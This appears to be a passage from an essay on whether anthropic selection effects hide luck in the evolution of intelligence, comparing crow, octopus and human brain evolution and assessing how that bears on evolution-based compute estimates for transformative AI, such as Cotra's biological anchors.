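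These papers strengthen the case that birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately, though partly from inherited components. The dispute isn't over, however. Quanta Magazine found one outside expert who thought Puelles was right and another who thought the results were closer to Karten's view. The birds were also chickens rather than crows, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied sensory circuits rather than circuits for planning. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* is more relevant to crows. It lists four features that may be necessary for complex cognition in birds, including a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, and treats all four as convergent.

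This dispute has only a limited bearing on how hard intelligence is to evolve. The shared ancestor of crows and chimpanzees was a lizardlike animal, presumably much less clever than a crow. Even if it already had the basic circuit, intelligence still rose greatly at least twice among its descendants, once in the line leading to crows and once in the line leading to chimpanzees. The 2025 papers add evidence that the circuit also evolved more than once.

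### Recent work on octopuses

Most of this dispute doesn't apply to octopuses, because their brains have so little in common with ours beyond neurons. *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods* describes a central brain wrapped around the gullet, with more than 30 lobes, including a group that handles learning and memory. This brain makes up only a third of the adult nervous system.

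Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, show that large brains can evolve in animals that mostly live alone and die soon after breeding. Biologists have often explained large brains in mammals by the demands of living in groups. If that were the only route, intelligence might depend on an unusual way of life. *Octopus Brains Defy a Long-Held Rule About Why Animals Evolve Intelligence* (Cockerill, 2026) reports a comparison of 79 cephalopod species. Those that live on the sea floor or in shallow water tended to have larger brains, while social life did not seem to be the main influence. The correlation doesn't prove that habitat caused the difference.

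Octopus intelligence may also have depended on luck. Cottier reports that shallow-water octopuses have a break in their ribosomal RNA, which helps make proteins, and that biologists have found this break in no other animal. Researchers engineered the break into bacteria, which then made proteins with fewer errors. Octopus tissue also contained fewer and smaller protein clumps than squid tissue, and such clumps can damage long-lived cells like neurons. The break appeared at about the time octopus nervous systems began to expand, but nobody has tested whether it affects intelligence.

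Suppose octopuses could not have become intelligent without a particular mutation. That mutation is still unlikely to have been an extreme fluke, because humans would exist whether or not octopuses had acquired it.

### What the lineages had in common

Convergent evolution cannot reveal luck that every lineage shared. Some of that luck may have been in Earth's geology or the layout of the Solar System, which seem unlikely to matter to an AI engineer. Luck in the design of neurons would matter more. Shulman and Bostrom treated nervous systems as having evolved only once, in which case the first neurons could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. They added that computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but might still leave out something important.

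According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, comb jellies, which are simple sea animals, probably evolved a nervous system independently of other animals. This is some evidence that nervous systems in general are not a fluke. But the comb jelly nervous system is a continuous mesh rather than a network of separate cells joined by synapses, so it is weaker evidence about the ordinary neurons on which octopus, crow and human brains all depend.

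The shared ancestor may also have had a less obvious advantage. Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some equally obscure trait could have made large brains possible in both octopuses and humans, and that evolving it could have taken extraordinary luck.

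*A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* suggests that two types of light-sensing cell and two populations of neurons may already have existed in the eye of the common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates, even though the two groups' eyes are a textbook case of convergence. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* likewise traces centralised nervous systems back to the ancestor we share with worms and cephalopods. If so, octopuses and humans started with more in common than their very different brains suggest.

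### The mass-extinction objection

A shared event could also make separate lineages less independent. A commenter on the forum summary of Shulman and Bostrom's paper posted charts in which brain size relative to body size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and began to rise only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs had been preventing more intelligent animals from evolving, ravens and elephants exist for the same reason we do, which makes them weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The commenter admitted that the data were old and that octopuses might not fit the pattern.

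Later fossil work supports only part of this. In 2011 Timothy Rowe and colleagues reported that the brains of early relatives of mammals had already reached mammalian proportions in the Early Jurassic, more than 100 million years before the extinction. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found in 2022 that placental mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies after the extinction, because their bodies grew faster. Several lineages independently evolved large brains some 10 million years later. Birds fit the objection better, since Daniel Ksepka and colleagues found in 2020 that major shifts in their relative brain size followed soon after the extinction.

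Octopuses fit it worst. Cottier dates the split between shallow-water and deep-water species to roughly 100 million years ago, and says the nervous systems of the shallow-water species grew rapidly as the animals adapted to their new surroundings. If that growth began soon after the split, it was under way long before the dinosaurs died out.

Even if the extinction was necessary for clever birds and mammals to evolve, selection effects could hide only a limited amount of luck in it. Earth has had several mass extinctions in the past half-billion years, so the chance of a suitable one is far higher than 1 in 10^1000. Several lineages then evolved large brains, which suggests that the rest of the path to crow or elephant intelligence was not very hard. Any need for the dinosaurs to die out also would not make AI harder to build.

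### From animal to human intelligence

All this evidence concerns intelligence well below the human level. Crows and octopuses may think in ways that work well up to a point but cannot support much greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare such ways of thinking to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that don't easily transfer to other tasks. The more likely this limit seems, the less animal intelligence shows about the difficulty of human-level AI.

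The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and already fill the niche of dominant tool-user. Most other clever animals, with the possible exception of whales and dolphins, can also handle tools, so one of them might have blocked the rest if it had reached the human level first. Human technology spread across the planet in a tiny fraction of the time that large brains take to evolve. We should therefore expect to see no second species at our level, even if the step from clever animal to human is fairly easy.

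In the slides, Shulman is left with three main possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist.
- There is a hard step between animals such as chimpanzees, crows and octopuses and humans.
- The shared ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend, and observers exist only where such a system evolved.

Of these hard steps, one just below the human level would weaken the evolutionary argument most, because the difficulty would lie in the abilities that engineers most want to reproduce. The timing evidence allows for one such step since our split from chimpanzees. Shulman warns that if there was none, AI might reach the human level soon after it reaches the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee.

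Luck in the ancestor's nervous system would be less of an obstacle. Many living animals inherited that system, including some with very small brains, and Shulman notes that nervous systems are comparatively easy to dissect and study. If engineers could recognise the crucial feature, they might be able to copy it without repeating the luck that produced it.

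## How the selection effect enters AI forecasts, and what AI progress has shown

Some forecasters use evolution to estimate how much computing power human-level AI might need. If evolution produced human intelligence with a certain amount of computation, then engineers who search at least as well should need no more. But the estimate includes only the computation done on Earth, where evolution succeeded, so it may leave out the computation done elsewhere, where evolution failed.

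### The cost of rerunning evolution

FLOP is a count of arithmetic operations, used to measure computation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, used to measure computing speed. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the speed needed to simulate a billion years of nervous systems in one year. They counted neurons rather than animals because testing a simulated animal's intelligence requires running its brain. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, insects have 10^24 neurons in total, and other animals bring the number to roughly 10^25.

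The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and the most detailed models take about 10^10. Treating groups of neurons as single units could reduce the simple model's requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies all of these figures by 10^9.

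- Low end: 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s
- High end: 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s

The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but the low end seems a thousand times too small. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice would produce 10^31.

The correction supports the paper's conclusion that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not be enough. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would just reach 10^31 FLOP/s but fall well short of 10^34.

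Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because evolution also selects for immune systems, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and often favours early breeding over learning. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a better-designed search might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing between these figures.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

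Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast combines six estimates, each based on a biological quantity such as the computation a human brain does while growing up. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons:

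10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. On Cotra's figures, there are so many nematodes that their nervous systems together do slightly more computation than those of all living humans.

Cotra's figure is in total FLOP, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is in FLOP per second. At their corrected low end of 10^34 FLOP/s, a year of computation takes about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's estimate.

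Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the five lower estimates of training computation a combined weight of 80%. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that training would take more computation than any of these estimates. She thought someone could defend 25% for this possibility but didn't see how anyone could defend 50%, though she allowed that she might have missed some arguments.

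The selection effect could be one such argument. When deriving the anchor, Cotra discusses several reasons it might be too low, including the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals, but makes no allowance for planets where evolution failed to produce intelligent life.

### Correcting for failed planets

In 2022 the researcher Ege Erdil pointed out that if evolution produces human-level intelligence on only a small fraction p of planets, one rerun of evolution would probably fail, and engineers would need about 1/p reruns to expect a success. If p is 10^-20, the upper bound on the compute needed rises from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP, and if p could be arbitrarily small, there is no upper bound.

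Erdil's partial answer draws on a point by the AI researcher John Schulman (not the Carl Shulman of the 2012 paper) that running one search for N times as long is usually much more useful than running N separate searches and keeping the best. A simulation can keep building on completed early steps past the point when a real planet would have become uninhabitable and any progress towards intelligence would have been lost.

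The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. If the chance of success in a given time is p, making success likely takes about (1/p)^(1/n) times as long. For p = 10^-20, the time needed increases by 20/n orders of magnitude.

| Number of hard steps | Increase in computation (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2 |

The value of p comes from Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that spread through space and visibly change the regions they occupy. In Hanson's median scenario, one such civilisation arises for every 10^20 planets. Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve.

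In their 2023 draft review, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of the anchor and estimated the size of each. They estimated that correcting for selection effects would add between zero and six orders of magnitude, placing the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. They took these limits from Erdil's work and warned that the limits depend heavily on Hanson's model.

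The case for zero is that the abilities that matter most for general intelligence may all have evolved in the last 10 million years, a very short time compared with the usual gap between hard steps. This argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's argument about mice, because animals could have failed to take a hard step for far longer than 10 million years before one lineage succeeded.

### How large the correction could be

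The correction could also exceed six orders of magnitude. We see no aliens, so expanding civilisations can't be very common nearby, but they could be far rarer than one per 10^20 planets. With six hard steps, a p of 10^-60 would add ten orders of magnitude, and Hard Intelligence, with a p of 10^-1000, would add about 167. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes such values hard to believe, but the self-sampling assumption (SSA) allows them if the universe is vast enough. Conversely, if most intelligent species never expand, intelligence is more common than Hanson's figure for expanding civilisations implies, and the correction should be smaller.

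The 20/n formula also assumes that the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are two hard steps, one taking 10 habitable periods on average and the other 5 × 10^18. The chance of completing both in one habitable period is about 10^-20, so the formula adds ten orders of magnitude. A simulation that ran 10^10 times as long would almost certainly complete the first step, but it would have only about a 1 in 500 million chance of completing the second. The true correction is therefore nearly 19 orders of magnitude.

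So 20/n is roughly the smallest correction for a given p and n. We can't infer how much larger the true figure is from the dates of the steps, because hard steps tend to take about the same time however difficult they are.

On the other hand, the correction should exclude luck that was needed only before the first neurons. Hanson's figure covers everything between a lifeless planet and a civilisation, while Cotra's begins with the first neurons, and an engineer with a computer doesn't have to repeat the origin of life. If the origin of life accounts for all of the low probability, the right correction is zero, even if p is 10^-20. If the same p comes from six equally hard steps, one of which came after the first neurons, the correction is about three orders of magnitude.

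In the worst case, the design of intelligence itself depended on luck. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical mind with two parts. Ordinary selection can improve one part, but the other, which contains most of the complexity, appears by sheer luck and replaces a crude mechanism that did the same job badly. An engineer would have to find that second part somehow, so the correction for the selection effect could be enormous.

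A correction of a few orders of magnitude matters little to Cotra's overall forecast. Cotra said in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting transformative AI*, that the estimate of training computation already spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra also places most of the weight on anchors based on human brains or the human genome, which we can study however lucky their evolution was. The correction matters much more to someone who thinks the evolution anchor nearly guarantees that a certain amount of computation will be enough.

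### Engineers compared with evolution

Yudkowsky discounts the problem for a different reason, arguing that a step that is hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. Evolution is slow even when it works. A mutation that improves fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and doing so takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000.

Evolution also can't aim for a design that is useful only once it is complete. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, and one exists in ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's fuel. But they are almost unknown in larger body parts because there are few useful intermediate stages. An engineer can plan the whole wheel before building it. Likewise, complex cells and multicellular life may each have been a hard step for evolution, but engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated machines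 out of complicated parts.

Machine learning had provided some evidence for this by 2020. Training AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, took about 10^23 FLOP. By Cotra's estimate, that is less than one second's worth of evolution's computation. If engineers searched no better than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny animals with neurons.

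Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that even something evolution achieves only after 10^100 tries can't be that hard in an absolute sense, because evolution is so stupid. This doesn't follow, because foresight helps only when a problem has structure to reason about. Someone guessing at random would need around 10^100 tries to open a lock with a 100-digit code, and a genius would need about as many if wrong guesses gave no clues.

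Engineers, however, have working examples of intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that if building a mouse-level AI turned out to be mysteriously difficult, researchers could study actual mice. A selection effect can hide how unlikely evolution was to find a design, but researchers can still study the design itself, though copying it might be very difficult.

### Has AI stalled below the level of a mouse?

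Yudkowsky also described what researchers might see if there were a hidden hard step. They would build fairly simple AIs that could improve themselves many times over, but these would all get stuck at about the same point, somewhere below the general intelligence of a mouse. AI might stay at the level of a lizard for twenty years. Yudkowsky thought this pattern would be surprising without a hard step, since different systems would normally get stuck in different places.

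With little confidence, Yudkowsky advised worrying about the first AI to get past that point. His argument for this was complicated and hard to simplify.

Nothing like this stall has appeared. Cotra's framework implied that the AI models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees but much less capable than mice. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes progress since then as mostly smooth. It identifies only two breaks in the trends, both accelerations, around 2010 and 2024.

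AI systems have meanwhile done many things that no mouse could. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI has gone well beyond that since. When Alexander wrote the review, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours and were close to completing tasks that take a day.

They did this with far less computation than evolution used. The review puts the training of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP and says that the computation available for training has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year. Six years at that rate gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20 seconds of evolution at Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s. Better algorithms have also made each operation about three times as useful each year, so a 2026 training run is worth about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in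 2020 terms, or roughly four hours of evolution, which is still almost 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

Cotra's forecast has turned out to be too slow. It put the likeliest date for transformative AI in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten considers about twenty years too late. The main mistake was to expect algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. A large hidden difficulty would have caused an error in the other direction, with AI falling behind the forecast. (The review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP rather than Cotra's 10^41. The higher figure matches a separate estimate by Erdil, based on the energy Earth receives from the Sun, and the difference doesn't affect the point about algorithms.)

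However, this is only a rough test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because AI didn't progress in order from lizard to mouse to chimpanzee abilities. Language models learned to write essays without first learning to find food or escape from a cat. Yudkowsky mentioned a possible exception like this, in which AI gets far ahead of lizards in some ways but still lacks something vital that mice have.

Robotics is the obvious place to look for such a gap. Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Cotra noted in 2020 that tasks like tying knots and folding had been difficult for traditional robots, although she expected that neural networks could do much of this work. Even a lasting gap in robotics would be weak evidence of a hidden hard step. It could reflect a shortage of training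 data, since people have recorded far more text than detailed information about movement. Octopuses and birds also evolved skilled control of very different bodies, so a selection effect can't easily hide extreme luck in the evolution of that ability, except in whatever they and humans inherited from a common ancestor.

### What AI's success says about evolution

AI's success is direct evidence, independent of the evolutionary argument, that engineers can build capable systems. It is probably much weaker evidence for premise 2, the claim that intelligence is not hard to evolve, though this is an untested inference. Language models learned mainly from text that people wrote, and that text exists only because evolution had already produced people.

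*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) considers symbolic language and the genetic code as possible bottlenecks. If language was a hard step, engineers didn't have to repeat it, because they trained their models on billions of pages of written language. The models could therefore succeed even if language evolves on almost no other planet. Engineers also borrowed the basic idea of a neural network from brains.

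Fairly simple networks have improved steadily as engineers made them larger. This counts somewhat against Hard Intelligence, because such progress is more likely if workable algorithms for intelligence are common. But the evidence is weaker because the networks were trained on human text, and a simple algorithm might be able to absorb human knowledge without being able to develop it from nothing.

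If you give Hard Intelligence a probability of one third and think AI progress like this was twice as likely if intelligence evolves easily, the probability falls to one fifth. If you think human text would have made the progress equally likely either way, the probability stays at one third.

Systems that learn without human examples are better evidence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and became stronger than the earlier version that had beaten the world's best players. But people gave it the rules and a clear measure of success, and Go requires only a narrow kind of intelligence. A closer test would be whether simulated animals with simple nervous systems could develop language and general reasoning without learning from human text.
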